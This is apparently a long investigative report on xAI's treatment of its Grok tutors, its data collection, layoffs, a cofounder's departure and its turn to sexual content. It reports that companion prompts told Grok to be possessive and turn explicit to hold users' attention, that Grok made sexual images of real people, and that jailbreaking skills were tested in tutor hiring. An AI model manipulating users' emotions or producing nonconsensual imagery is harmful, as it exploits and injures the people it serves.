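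xAI asked tutors to sign the form before the April meeting. At the meeting, one participant asked the company to state explicitly, "for the record", whether there was "some option to opt out". The project leader again referred people to the contacts on the slide. Nobody told the tutors clearly that they could refuse, or that they could not.

A week later they received a document titled "AI Tutor's Role in Advancing xAI's Mission". It stated that tutors "will actively participate in gathering or providing data", such as audio recordings and video sessions, and called this data "a job requirement".

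Business Insider, however, found that dozens of employees had objected and that several had opted out, so at least some people could refuse in practice. They may have refused before the document arrived, or their managers may have chosen not to enforce it. Both accounts could also be true under the document's wording, because a tutor could perhaps have supplied other kinds of data and skipped Project Skippy. Lim reportedly said that xAI needed the data, which does not establish that every tutor had to provide it.

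It is not publicly known what happened to the people who opted out, including whether xAI gave them other recording work or held the refusal against them. No reporter has identified a tutor who lost their job over it. But a tutor on a six-month contract who had read the words "job requirement" could reasonably have expected to be dismissed for refusing. Some of those who signed might have refused if they had known that colleagues were refusing and keeping their jobs.

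Tutors may also have had different expectations of the job. xAI's advertisements mention supplying data such as voice and, for some roles, video, so applicants who read them had some notice, but tutors hired earlier to rate written answers may not have had any.

### Biometric privacy law

Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law is the strictest in the United States. According to The IT Law Wiki, it protects voiceprints and scans of face geometry, among other things, but excludes photographs. The law would probably not cover an ordinary video of a tutor talking until software measured the tutor's face, for example by mapping the positions of the eyes and mouth, or extracted the distinctive pattern of the voice.

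A system that learns facial expressions may well take such measurements, but xAI has not described its method. The company could also argue that it was not trying to identify anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Illinois law covers face data only if it can identify a person. That ruling would help xAI more if it kept the measurements separate from tutors' names than if it labelled each file with the name of the person in it.

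Where it applies, the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2017) requires a company to obtain a written release from people before it collects their biometric data. The company must also first tell them in writing that it is collecting or storing the data, for what specific purpose, and how long it will keep and use the data.

xAI would not necessarily have broken this law by making the recordings compulsory for its tutors. The law, as amended in August 2024, accepts a release that an employee signs "as a condition of employment". An Illinois employer can therefore make staff choose between signing and losing their jobs, provided that it has given them the required information.

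The terms of the licence could cause xAI more difficulty:

- **Purpose:** if the written notice mentioned only teaching Grok to read faces, using the data to animate a companion might be a different purpose. Lim's spoken explanation would not meet a requirement for notice in writing.
- **Duration:** a company must destroy the data once it has served its purpose, or within three years of its last dealings with the person, whichever comes first. A perpetual licence is hard to square with that.
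- **Transfer:** the law forbids companies to sell, lease or otherwise profit from people's biometric identifiers. A right to sub-license could lead xAI to break that rule, depending on what it passed on and for what return.

People in Illinois can sue under the law themselves, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one. These sums have led to large class actions against companies with many customers or workers, but Project Skippy was much smaller. Even if 200 participants had all lived in Illinois and each had won $5,000, xAI would have owed $1 million, a small amount for a company of its size.

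The law also generally applies only to events that took place mainly in Illinois, so a tutor recording at home in Chicago would have a much better case than one in xAI's California office. Nobody has reported how many participants lived in Illinois, or that any of them has sued. Texas and Washington also have biometric laws, but leave enforcement to the state.

California, where xAI had its main office, gives employees of large companies the right to request deletion of their personal information, with exceptions. This right is less useful once training has finished, because xAI could delete a video but would have to train a new model without it to remove what Grok had learned from it.

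### Tax returns and rival chatbots

Gizmodo, citing the Journal, reports that besides Project Skippy, xAI instructed tutors to open accounts in their own names with OpenAI, Replit and Bolt and collect examples of how those companies' products responded to particular requests. This may have breached the companies' terms of service.

In early 2026 xAI offered employees $420 each for their tax returns, so that Grok could improve at tax questions before the 15 April filing deadline. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026), which relied on internal chats, reported in May that xAI had still not paid two months after the offer. The offer of money suggests that the request was voluntary. A tax return is at least as sensitive as a video, since it can show a person's income, address, family and debts.

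### The August 2026 plan to train Grok on SpaceX's staff

On 11 August 2026 SpaceX posted on X a recording of a half-hour staff meeting. In it, Musk said the company would train Grok "on the sum total of all SpaceX information", including its employees' work. "So in a way, it will be trained on you," he told them. The plan could reach far more people than Project Skippy, because SpaceX has at least 22,000 employees, many of whom build rockets or run its satellite internet service and had never worked on AI.

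The commercial reason for the plan is fairly clear. Companies have already used most of the text that is easy to find on the internet, so records of skilled employees solving problems are valuable. The Next Web's *Musk says SpaceX AI will out-earn rockets by September* connected the plan with Grok Bot, a set of AI agents that SpaceXAI launched the same day. Grok Bot signs into applications and carries out multi-step tasks, the kind of work Meta had hoped to teach its agents by recording its own staff.

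Musk gave staff a different reason. He called them "some of the very best humans on Earth" and said they would "effectively be the parents of the AI", which would inherit their thoughts, ideas and beliefs. His argument is that a model trained on decent people will behave decently. But engineering files and work messages mainly show how people do their jobs, and contain little about what they would refuse to do. xAI's tutors are closer to Musk's description of parents, since they rate Grok's answers against a written set of principles. *SpaceX discusses buying data for AI models from failed startups*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reported that SpaceXAI still employed tutors in September. It also reported informal talks about buying customer and operational data from failed companies.

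"All SpaceX information" could cover design documents, code, emails and private chats, or only some of these. Employees may write less frankly about safety complaints if their messages could become training material. Another risk is that the training data could include confidential information from outside the company. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes an inquiry at Cursor, a coding start-up that was developing Grok Bot while SpaceX was buying it. Cursor engineers noticed the potential problem in the weeks before the August launch.

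Musk gave employees no details about the data or how the company would collect it. *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026) reported that SpaceX had not publicly explained how it would handle employees' information and did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Tech Brew found it unclear whether staff could opt out. Musk encouraged employees to use the company's AI at work to help "make it better".

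## The dismissal of more than 500 data annotators, September 2025

Two months after xAI told its tutors to install Hubstaff, it dismissed at least 500 of them in one evening, and three days later it dismissed more than 100 other workers. The company said it wanted fewer generalists and many more specialists. Most public information about the episode comes from Business Insider, which saw internal messages and spoke to unnamed current and former workers.

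### From 5 to 16 September

Most of the team's managers lost access to Slack before the tutors did. Al-Sibai wrote in *Elon Musk Appears to Now Be Firing the People Behind Grok* that many of the managers were still posting there on Friday 5 September. Over the weekend xAI deactivated the accounts of at least nine. There had been around a dozen managers, according to Business Insider's *Leadership changes hit the xAI team training Grok*. One of the nine had been in charge of the others and had earlier worked on data annotation for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

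Diego Pasini, who had joined xAI that January, took over. He held a quick series of one-to-one meetings in which staff had to present their work and explain how they added value. One worker said the meetings had created a "sense of panic". Two employees criticised Pasini on Slack and lost their accounts within hours, according to Landymore's *Elon Musk Fires 500 Staff at xAI*. The timing suggests xAI was punishing them, but it may already have planned to dismiss them.

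On Thursday 11 September Pasini announced on Slack that staff would take tests to determine their future roles. They had less than 24 hours to finish. On Friday night xAI emailed at least 500 people to say that it was cutting most of its generalist tutors and that they had lost their jobs. They lost access to Slack within 20 to 30 minutes, and several people learned of their dismissal only when they were locked out. xAI also closed many of its public Slack channels, so the remaining staff had fewer places to ask what was happening. The same evening Lily Lim, the head of legal affairs, wrote on X that the company was "hiring like crazy".

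At a team-wide meeting on Monday 15 September, Pasini told the remaining staff that they could "breathe a sigh of relief" because xAI planned no more cuts. The company had capped attendance at 500, about half the team, so some people could not get in. A few hours later, xAI dismissed more than 100 workers. Devin Kim also lost his job that evening, according to his lawsuit.

It is unclear whether Pasini knew that more cuts were coming. If he did not, someone above him was deciding who stayed on his team. Many of those dismissed on Monday appeared to work abroad through outside agencies, so he may have been thinking only of people xAI employed directly. One worker said it was now hard to trust any promise of job security.

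### The overnight tests

The tests covered science and technology subjects, coding, safety and audio. Two other topics, Grok's "Personality and Model Behavior" and "Shitposters and Doomscrollers", were closer to Grok's public image. Shitposters post deliberately silly or provocative material online, and doomscrollers cannot stop scrolling through bad news.

Former workers said the "shitposters" test required them to rank posts on X from "Weak" to "Banger", pick out spam, share their favourite memes and supply a screenshot of their own activity on X. They also had to rate memes that included several sexual or violent images, including one of a woman being sexually assaulted.

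Part of this was relevant to the job, because Grok replies to people on X and a tutor who cannot recognise sarcasm or spam there will misjudge many of its replies. But a ranking from "Weak" to "Banger" has no correct answer except the one xAI prefers, so the test could show whether a worker shared the company's sense of humour but not much about their judgement. The screenshot would have favoured heavy users of X, and it could also have revealed a worker's politics. In February 2025 one tutor had told Business Insider that xAI's training for new tutors seemed designed to filter out people with left-leaning views. No one has shown that the company used the screenshots to do this.

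The audio test was much simpler. Workers listened to two clips and had to tell an AI-generated voice from a human one. If that was the whole test, someone guessing had a 50% chance of passing.

Business Insider gave no sample questions from the safety test. The best guide to what the test should have measured is xAI's job advertisement *Safety Tutor*, which is undated but lists the higher pay range the company introduced around the time of the cuts. xAI wanted people who could find weaknesses in AI models, including by jailbreaking them, and apply safety policies to difficult cases. It preferred applicants with red-teaming experience. An overnight test can show whether someone knows the common jailbreaking methods, but it is a poor measure of persistence, which matters in red teaming because a model may refuse a request many times before a tester finds wording that works.

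xAI already had better evidence about its tutors than any of these tests could supply. They did much of their work on the Starfleet platform, so xAI could have compared months of each person's ratings with those of colleagues who had seen the same answers. Such a comparison would also have been fairer to people who could not give up a night at short notice. Two workers told Business Insider that they stayed up through the night, and another ran out of time.

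The scores are unlikely to have decided who was dismissed, because the tests were due that same day and xAI had only a few hours to mark them and choose at least 500 people. Software could have marked some answers that quickly, but xAI probably chose many of those people beforehand. The tests may have mattered more for the people who stayed, whom Pasini planned to sort into specialist teams on Tuesday 16 September.

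### How many people left

The figures come from xAI's Slack membership, which workers watched fall as the emails went out on Friday evening. Business Insider saw a tally of more than 1,500 members before the dismissals and around 1,000 after them, a drop of about a third. By the following Tuesday there were about 900 members, roughly 600 people, or 40%, fewer than before the dismissals.

These Slack membership counts fit the reported dismissals of at least 500 and more than 100 people. They are weaker confirmation than they appear, because Business Insider may have based its estimate of 500 partly on them. Resignations and new hires that weekend would also have changed the counts, which could include agency workers whom xAI did not employ.

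The share of tutors who lost their jobs is also uncertain. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* counted all 1,500 people as members of the data annotation team, but Business Insider described the tally as the membership of the company's internal Slack, which might have included engineers. In March 2025, xAI had about 300 staff who were not tutors. If the tally included that many, there were about 1,200 tutors before the cuts, and the loss of 600 would have halved their number.

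### xAI's case for specialists

When Reuters asked about the dismissals, xAI pointed to a post on X in which the company said it would immediately increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold and was hiring across many fields (Reuters, *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators*, 2025).

There is a reasonable argument for preferring specialists. A generalist can usually tell whether an answer is clear and follows instructions, but may not notice a mistake in a tax calculation or a drug dose. As a chatbot improves, its remaining mistakes are more often ones only an expert would catch. The new roles also paid more, at $45 to $100 an hour compared with $35 to $65 before. Pasini promised existing tutors a 10% raise, which would have taken the lowest-paid from $35 an hour to $38.50, still well below the new minimum.

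The division between generalists and specialists was less clear than xAI's announcement implied. Its 16 open roles included "Memes and Headline Commentary" and Grok's "Personality and Behavior", and Pasini planned a small group for politics. Generalists had already worked on Grok's personality. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* reported that specialists, like generalists, would supply audio recordings and video sessions. Some of the people who lost their jobs on Friday could presumably have done the new jobs, and xAI has not explained why it did not move more of them into those roles.

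xAI may also have wanted to save money. Unlike most AI companies, it hired many of its US tutors directly, which gave it more control and privacy but could cost more than using agencies. At the old rates, 500 tutors working 40 hours a week would have cost between $700,000 and $1.3 million a week in wages. A tenfold expansion at higher pay would have cost far more than xAI saved, so this explanation is more convincing if the expansion did not happen.

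### Final pay

xAI told the US tutors it dismissed on Friday that it would pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November, whichever came first. For someone with a contract that ran into December, that meant about eleven weeks' pay without work. A tutor with a contract due to end on 30 September would have received less than three. Tutors on six-month contracts could therefore receive very different amounts depending only on when they had started.

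Workers on international contracts had no such assurance. They learned that their agency "would be in touch" about next steps in their employment. An agency might have found them other work, paid them for a notice period or ended the contract, depending on its terms and local law. What they received has not become public.

### Diego Pasini and Jack Garabedian

Pasini had finished high school in 2023 and was on leave from the University of Pennsylvania. xAI hired him after he won a hackathon it held in San Francisco. Musk began following him on X in early September, after Pasini wrote that "any person with half a brain" knew that all of Musk's companies were "in their infancy", a claim Musk called "probably true".

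The change in experience is more relevant than Pasini's age, which attracted most of the attention. Pasini had shown that he could build software quickly. His predecessor, by Landymore's account, had managed data annotation at Tesla for more than a decade, where the work also depends on getting hundreds of people to apply the same rules consistently. Pasini had to learn to do this just as the team lost most of its other managers.

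xAI kept him in the job and gave him more to do. In February 2026 The Information listed him as head of both the AI tutors and Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. After SpaceX bought the company, he reported to Matthew Monson, an executive at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Two of the people who ran specialist training then left. Jack Schwaiger, who oversaw medicine, law and science, went in April, and Jeffrey Weichsel, who was responsible for finance, also left after more than a year at xAI.

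On 8 June 2026 xAI told staff that Jack Garabedian would replace Pasini, according to an internal note described in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). Garabedian was a Starlink engineer who had worked at SpaceX since 2021. Daily Tribune's *xAI shakes up Grok leadership* (2026) adds that he had worked on Starlink's deployment in Ukraine and on customer operations, where he helped introduce Grok. Neither report mentions experience of data annotation or AI safety. The appointment came four days before SpaceX's share sale, and the Daily Tribune took it as a sign that Musk was relying more on SpaceX executives he trusted.

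### Whether the tenfold expansion happened

xAI made two different promises in September 2025. On X, it said it would increase the number of specialists tenfold. At the meeting on 15 September, according to workers who attended, Pasini said the whole data annotation team would grow to ten times its size. Starting from about 900 people, that would have meant roughly 9,000 tutors, equal to about two-fifths of SpaceX's entire full-time workforce the following March.

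The team did not grow on that scale. In June 2026 Bloomberg wrote that Garabedian would lead "hundreds of experts", which suggests that the team was no bigger than it had been after the cuts. The narrower promise, about specialists, is harder to check because xAI never published how many it started with. If it had 50 in September 2025, reaching 500 would have fulfilled the promise.

xAI did recruit specialists. From January 2026 it looked for accountants, scientists and even comedians, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported. But it was cutting jobs during the same months. It dismissed more tutors in early March, and by the middle of that month it was advertising for bankers, traders and credit analysts to teach Grok about finance, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) found.

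xAI also had more than 600 contractors producing training data for Macrohard, a project to build AI that could do the work of a whole software company. It stopped that work in February 2026 because of faults in the model and problems with how it was collecting the data, according to an internal memo described by Digital Today. xAI had expected to resume within two to four weeks but had not done so when Digital Today published its report. Even if xAI had counted all of these contractors as tutors, the total would have been far below 9,000.

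In early June 2026 xAI paused all hiring of specialist tutors. Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*, a Spanish-language version of Bloomberg's story, attributes the pause at least partly to an overloaded human resources department that often could not process new candidates. The unnamed sources described the freeze as temporary, and xAI did not comment. Their explanation suggests that the company still wanted more tutors than it could take on.

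Later advertisements support them. On 22 July xAI advertised for someone to prepare new tutors so that the Human Data team could "scale rapidly" (*Onboarding & Training Specialist*, 2026). The duties included arranging equipment and logins before a tutor's first day, which had gone wrong the previous summer when xAI ran short of Chromebooks. Three weeks later it advertised for managers who could use AI agents to improve the tutors' work (*Human Data Manager*, 2026). If agents take over some of the rating and checking, xAI may never need the thousands of people it promised to hire.

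### The effect on safety work

The dismissals removed people who could notice when Grok did something dangerous. Besides rating answers, tutors had to flag possible legal problems, including defamation and the exposure of private details such as Social Security numbers. Generalists were well placed to do this because they saw many kinds of material. A finance specialist is less likely to come across a conversation in which Grok helps a user harass someone.

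However, some tutors had worked on a "political neutrality" project, for which xAI told them to challenge Grok with questions about subjects such as feminism and gender identity, then adjust its answers. The method resembles red teaming, but part of the aim was to make Grok less cautious about topics that might offend people and more open to ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories. The number of tutors who left is therefore a poor measure of how much safety testing xAI lost.

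The reorganisation may have improved one part of that testing. Once safety became a specialism, xAI could pay up to $100 an hour for people who knew how to jailbreak a model and understood the danger of biological weapons. A small group of skilled testers could find more serious weaknesses than hundreds of generalists finding them by chance. xAI has not said how many safety tutors it employed before or after the cuts. It later closed the job advertisement, perhaps because it had filled the posts or had stopped looking.

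xAI may also have given some of the work to other staff. In another job advertisement, *Manager, Safety Operations*, it preferred candidates who had managed safety teams at a social media company and led red teaming of language models. Such a manager could use reports of abuse on X to decide what to test in Grok, but might also spend most of their time enforcing the rules on X.

The loss of managers may have done more damage than the loss of any one group of tutors. Testers need to know who will look at a dangerous answer and who can get engineers to fix it. Over one weekend, at least nine of the people most likely to know this left, and Pasini had little time to learn from them before he began reorganising the team. The AI safety team had only two or three members to help fill the gap. The remaining tutors had also seen two colleagues lose their accounts within hours of criticising the new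 head of the team, so some may have hesitated to tell him that one of his projects was unsafe.

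## Igor Babuschkin's departure to fund safety work

Igor Babuschkin, the cofounder who ran engineering at xAI, announced on 13 August 2025 that he was leaving to support AI safety research and invest in startups. He praised xAI and Musk and criticized neither. A year later he was running a company that helps businesses train their own AI models, and there was little public sign that he had funded safety research.

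### From StarCraft to the Memphis cluster

Babuschkin's parents left Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed, and he studied at the Technical University of Dortmund in Germany, according to the Russian news outlet RBC. He became a research engineer at DeepMind, moved to OpenAI and returned to DeepMind before helping to found xAI in 2023. The Decoder's *A conversation with Max Tegmark inspired AI co-founder Igor Babuschkin shift to safer AI* names him as a technical lead on DeepMind's AlphaStar, a system that beat professional players of the strategy video game StarCraft. CNA's *XAI co-founder's startup River AI raises $1.1 billion* reports that he led large-scale training at OpenAI. These jobs focused on making AI systems more capable, and none of the accounts of his career mentions a post in safety research.

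At xAI, Babuschkin was responsible for engineering, infrastructure and applied AI projects. He said he had written many of the company's early training tools. He was proudest of Colossus, a "supercluster" in Memphis, Tennessee, where thousands of GPUs work together to train a single model. He wrote that "industry veterans" had told the team it would be impossible to build the cluster in 120 days.

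His figure is close to the one in the Puck article *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026), which says Musk brought the site online in 122 days. Both numbers may come from xAI's own count. Babuschkin credited the speed to hard work and team spirit, while Puck gives part of the credit to dozens of gas turbines. The speed depended on equipment as well as effort, because a data centre with its own turbines does not have to wait for a larger connection to the electricity grid. It is unclear how much of the work was Babuschkin's, since building a data centre takes many people and he was describing his own role.

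### The announcement

Babuschkin described his departure in a post on X. He recalled that when he first met Musk, they talked for hours about AI and agreed that the world needed a new kind of AI company. He had asked himself "How could we ensure that this technology is used for good?" and noted that Musk had warned about the dangers of powerful AI for years. By his account, concern about safety had brought him to xAI.

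The same concern gave Babuschkin a reason to leave. He had recently had dinner with Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, who showed him a photograph of his two young sons and asked how people could build AI safely enough for children to flourish. Babuschkin said the question had moved him deeply. He ended by writing that "the singularity is near, but humanity's future is bright!" The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that nobody can predict what follows.

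Tegmark, Babuschkin's dinner companion, had been a leading supporter of a public call in 2023 to pause the training of the most powerful AI models. Musk had signed it too, so an xAI founder could admire Tegmark without breaking with Musk. Tegmark's institute had also given xAI a D for safety a month before Babuschkin resigned, but news reports on Babuschkin's post do not mention the grade.

Much of the post was about what Babuschkin had learned from Musk. Entrepreneur quotes two "priceless" lessons. The first was to be "fearless" in working on technical problems personally, and Babuschkin described Musk flying to a data centre and staying all night with the team until they fixed a fault. The second was to have a "maniacal" sense of urgency, and he wrote that xAI "executes at ludicrous speed" and had released frontier models faster than any company in history.

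Musk replied, "Thanks for helping build @xAI! We wouldn't be here without you." SiliconANGLE, which printed the exchange in *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI, is leaving the company* (2025), wrote that Babuschkin "only had good things to say" about his former employer.

### Whether he left in protest

Babuschkin resigned five weeks after Grok praised Hitler on X. Grok 4 had been on sale for about as long and still had no model card. Users had also begun making nude videos of public figures with a new Grok feature, and xAI's legal head, Robert Keele, had left earlier that month, as Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Co-founder Babuschkin Departs To Launch AI Safety Investment Firm* noted. The Decoder wrote that the timing suggested "internal tensions and ethical concerns may have played a role", but acknowledged that Babuschkin had not made the connection himself.

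The Decoder cites no one who worked with Babuschkin, so this is an inference from dates. The dates are poor evidence because xAI had a scandal or a disputed launch in most months of 2025. If he had resigned in March, people might have linked it to the February change to Grok's prompt, over which he had publicly defended the company.

Babuschkin's praise for speed is harder to reconcile with leaving in protest. If he had left because he thought xAI released models too quickly, he could have thanked Musk without mentioning pace, but he presented urgency as one of the best things he had learned.

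A polite farewell proves little by itself, as Devin Kim's cheerful one showed. Babuschkin had reasons to be careful. Cofounders usually hold large stakes in their companies, and public criticism could have made it harder for xAI to raise money. The company raised $20 billion the following January, according to Puck. He was also about to look for investments in an industry where Musk has great influence.

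Babuschkin's contract probably allowed him to describe a risk he had seen, though it may have barred him from disparaging the company. This assumes that his agreement as a cofounder matched what xAI told the Future of Life Institute about its staff contracts.

In his complaint, Kim says he warned Jimmy Ba, Guodong Zhang and several others about Grok, but he does not list Babuschkin. If Babuschkin had been fighting for more testing in the summer of 2025, Kim would have had reason to approach him and later to mention him as an ally. But Kim may have left him out simply because Kim reported to Ba, or because Babuschkin had left before Kim presented his main findings.

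Babuschkin's departure may have been motivated by safety without being a protest against xAI. Reuters' *XAI co-founder Babuschkin departs to launch AI safety investment firm* (2025) noted that Musk had launched xAI while accusing the rest of the industry of lax safety standards. Babuschkin said he joined because he wanted AI to benefit humanity. If he had believed in 2025 that xAI was the best place to pursue that aim, he would have had little reason to do so elsewhere. He may have concluded that a company racing to build frontier models could not give safety research the attention it needed, without thinking xAI worse than its competitors.

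That reading leaves open whether he used his influence to improve safety at xAI. As head of engineering, he was better placed than an outside investor to require a second person's approval for changes to Grok, or to assign more engineers to a safety team of two or three. If he tried and failed, his departure would be closer to a protest than he admitted. His later interest in safety would seem rather sudden if he did not try, or if he thought the company's safeguards were good enough. No colleague has publicly said which is right.

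Babuschkin may also have left for reasons unrelated to safety. He had worked at the company for more than two years, including the intense effort at Memphis, and other cofounders had already left. Fortune lists Kyle Kosic, who joined OpenAI in 2024, and Christian Szegedy, who left in February 2025. Successful engineers with money to invest also commonly start their own firms.

### What Babuschkin Ventures set out to fund

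Babuschkin called his new firm Babuschkin Ventures. Reuters' headline called it an "AI safety investment firm", and The Decoder wrote that it would back research and startups concerned with the safety and ethics of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Babuschkin's own description, quoted by SiliconANGLE, was broader. He said the firm would support AI safety and also invest in startups building "AI and agentic systems that advance humanity and unlock the mysteries of our universe".

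The quotation describes research grants and startup investments, and only the grants are clearly safety work. A grant might pay a university group to study whether AI agents deceive their users and to publish the results, with no financial return to the funder. An investor buys a share of a company and profits if it grows. A startup that sells an agent for booking freight might be a good investment and do nothing for safety. If its agents became widespread and acted unpredictably, it would add to the problems the grant was meant to solve.

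Investors can fund safety work and still make money, for example by backing a company that tests other developers' models for dangerous abilities or monitors agents for signs of cheating. But such a company's customers are the developers it checks, so it has a commercial reason not to be too strict. Research that produces no product, such as a finding that a popular safeguard fails, usually depends on grants.

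Babuschkin did not promise to put all his money into safety. He gave no total for the fund and no split between research and startups, so he could have spent nearly all of it on companies building AI agents without breaking his promise.

### The fund's record

News coverage of Babuschkin in the year after the announcement mentions no grants or investments by Babuschkin Ventures, no amounts of money, and no employees other than him. The public record therefore does not show whether he has funded any safety research or whether the firm has operated on any scale.

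The firm may still have been active. Private investment firms in the United States have no general duty to announce their deals, and a founder spending his own money does not need staff or outside investors. Babuschkin could have funded researchers or startups in small amounts without announcing it.

Large commitments would be harder to miss. Startups normally name well-known investors when they announce a funding round, and academic researchers usually acknowledge their funders in their papers. A grant made in late 2025 might not have produced a paper within a year, so the lack of acknowledgements is weaker evidence than the lack of startup announcements.

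### River AI

Babuschkin's new company, River AI, was incorporated in Nevada on 20 April 2026, eight months after he left xAI, according to The Next Web's *River AI raised $1.1bn to let companies train and keep their own models* (2026). The company announced the funding on 11 August, almost a year after his farewell post. The Next Web wrote that he had left xAI "initially to set up a venture firm", but did not say whether that firm still exists.

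| | Babuschkin Ventures | River AI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 2025 | August 2026 |
| Stated purpose | Support AI safety research; invest in startups building AI and agents | Help companies train, adapt and own AI models; build personal AI |
| Money | Not disclosed | $1.1 billion |
| Named backers | None | General Catalyst and AMP PBC (leading), Nvidia, AMD Ventures, Y Combinator, Temasek |

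River AI runs an online service that lets customers adapt open-weight models, whose trained files anyone can download. One of its methods is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's original numbers fixed and trains a much smaller set that adjusts the results. For example, a layer that is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. A typical LoRA adjustment leaves that grid unchanged and trains two grids of 4,096 by 16, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. River AI also offers reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from a score. The company says a complex run takes 15 to 20 minutes.

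This is close to what Babuschkin did at xAI, where he built training tools and the infrastructure to run them. River AI's customers can use such tools without employing their own infrastructure engineers. The company justifies this in terms of ownership, saying in its announcement that it wants to put AI "directly in the hands of the people and organizations who use it".

Whether this helps or harms safety depends on which danger one has in mind. Someone who mainly fears that a few companies will control AI could see River AI as continuing to address Babuschkin's stated concern. He said AI should feel as if it works for the person using it, "not the lab that trained it". But a customer who can retrain a model can also weaken its refusals of dangerous requests, deliberately or by accident. News reports on the funding do not describe limits on what customers may train a model to do, though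 River AI's terms of service may set some.

Babuschkin's reported spending suggests that his attention went to River AI rather than to funding safety work. Forbes' *xAI Cofounder Igor Babuschkin In Talks To Raise Up To $1 Billion* (2026) reported in May, citing unnamed people familiar with the deal, that he was putting up to $100 million of his own money into the company. A tenth of that would pay 20 safety researchers $500,000 each for a year, a group many times larger than the safety team he left at xAI. He may have made such grants privately, but the only large commitment reported is to River AI, which sells training.

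## Grok's turn to sexual content and the loss of safety staff, 2025 to 2026

While Babuschkin still led engineering, Musk began pressing xAI to make Grok more popular. The company then released sexual companions and permissive image tools, and within about eight months regulators on three continents were investigating images Grok had made.

### "User active seconds"

Musk left the US government in May 2025 and became a constant presence at xAI's offices, sometimes sleeping there. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that he championed a new metric in meeting after meeting, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking with Grok.

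Such a metric favours long conversations over useful ones. Someone who asks Grok for a tax deadline may be finished in 40 seconds. Half an hour of chat with a companion adds 1,800 seconds, as much as 45 such questions, whether or not it is useful.

xAI wrote instructions for its companions that suited this aim. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained and verified source code from Grok's website, in which xAI told Ani to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", to be jealous and possessive, and to turn explicit readily. If a conversation stalled, another companion was to "toss in a fun question or a random story". This is the firmest evidence that xAI set out to hold people's attention, because it is the company's own text and does not depend on anyone's memory.

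xAI also gave its image and video generator, Imagine, a "spicy" setting. In August 2025 Musk posted that "spicy mode" had helped earlier technologies such as VHS succeed, according to CNN's Hadas Gold, in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. But people who bought pornography on VHS were mostly watching performers who had agreed to appear. An image generator can make sexual pictures of anyone whose photograph is online.

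Sexual content seems to have drawn users to Grok. In June 2026 The Information reported that two recent xAI employees estimated that "well over half" of Grok's traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult role-play and similar activity (quoted in Gruber, 2026). Herald Business, a Korean outlet that summarised the report, said that Grok's coding model also received a significant share of such requests, apparently because it was cheaper.

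The estimate is rough. "Traffic" could mean requests, time or computing load, and the share would differ greatly depending on the measure, because a video takes far more computing power than a line of chat. SpaceX could settle the question but has not. Herald Business noted that when the company told investors its models made 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month in early 2026, it did not mention that many of them were sexual.

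### What xAI asked of its tutors

Some weeks before Musk left government, xAI sent its Human Data team a waiver asking them to pledge to work with profane content, including sexual material. Two former employees told Siddiqui and colleagues that they had received it, and the reporters obtained a copy. xAI warned in the waiver that the material might be traumatising or cause psychological stress. The date suggests that the company had decided to accept such work before Musk's campaign to increase use peaked, although he controlled xAI throughout.

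Soon after Musk's return, human resources told the team to ask job candidates whether they were comfortable with explicit material. Three people said xAI had originally advised staff on several teams to skip sexual content when labelling, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. Two people said this had changed by the summer. One of them, who worked on the image generator, heard that it was fine to label AI-made nudes. The other said the audio team regularly trained Grok on explicit conversations, some depicting sexual violence.

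A manager told the reporters that the explicit audio came up while the team was training Grok to take part in sexual conversations. Some of the audio came from drivers and passengers talking to the chatbot in Tesla cars. There can also be a good safety reason to label such material, since engineers need examples of what a filter should block.

Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* (2025), published that September, has the widest set of interviews, with more than 30 current and former xAI workers. Twelve of them said they had encountered sexually explicit material, including users' requests for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025). Futurism wrote that the twelve encountered explicit material regularly. Business Insider also wrote that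 some workers had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The figure of twelve out of thirty interviewed workers can't be used to estimate the share of all tutors who saw such things, because workers with a disturbing story had more reason to speak to a reporter. But the interviews show that the exposure went beyond one or two people on one project.

Project Rabbit, in which tutors transcribed users' conversations with Grok, was one source of the sexual content that xAI workers encountered. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’* reported that many of the conversations were explicit and that one worker compared the job to "eavesdropping". The users may not have expected a person to listen.

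American law requires online services that learn of child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The center said that xAI had filed no reports of AI-generated material in 2024, according to Particle's *xAI Workers Describe Exposure to Explicit Material and AI-Generated CSAM*, a summary by a news aggregator. Grok had few features that year that could have produced such images, and its own image generator came out only in December. The tutors' accounts mostly concern 2025, so a figure for that year would better show whether xAI reported what they found.

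Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that a company faces a more difficult problem, with more grey areas, if it does not draw a hard line at unpleasant content. Unlike a company that refuses all sexual requests, one that permits some must judge whether the person shown is real, has consented and is an adult, and it may not be able to tell any of this from the picture.

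Herald Business reported that some engineers were also disturbed that Grok made pornography from photographs of real people, and that some left after xAI assigned them to Ani instead of technical projects. It did not name those who left or give their number.

### The warnings from X

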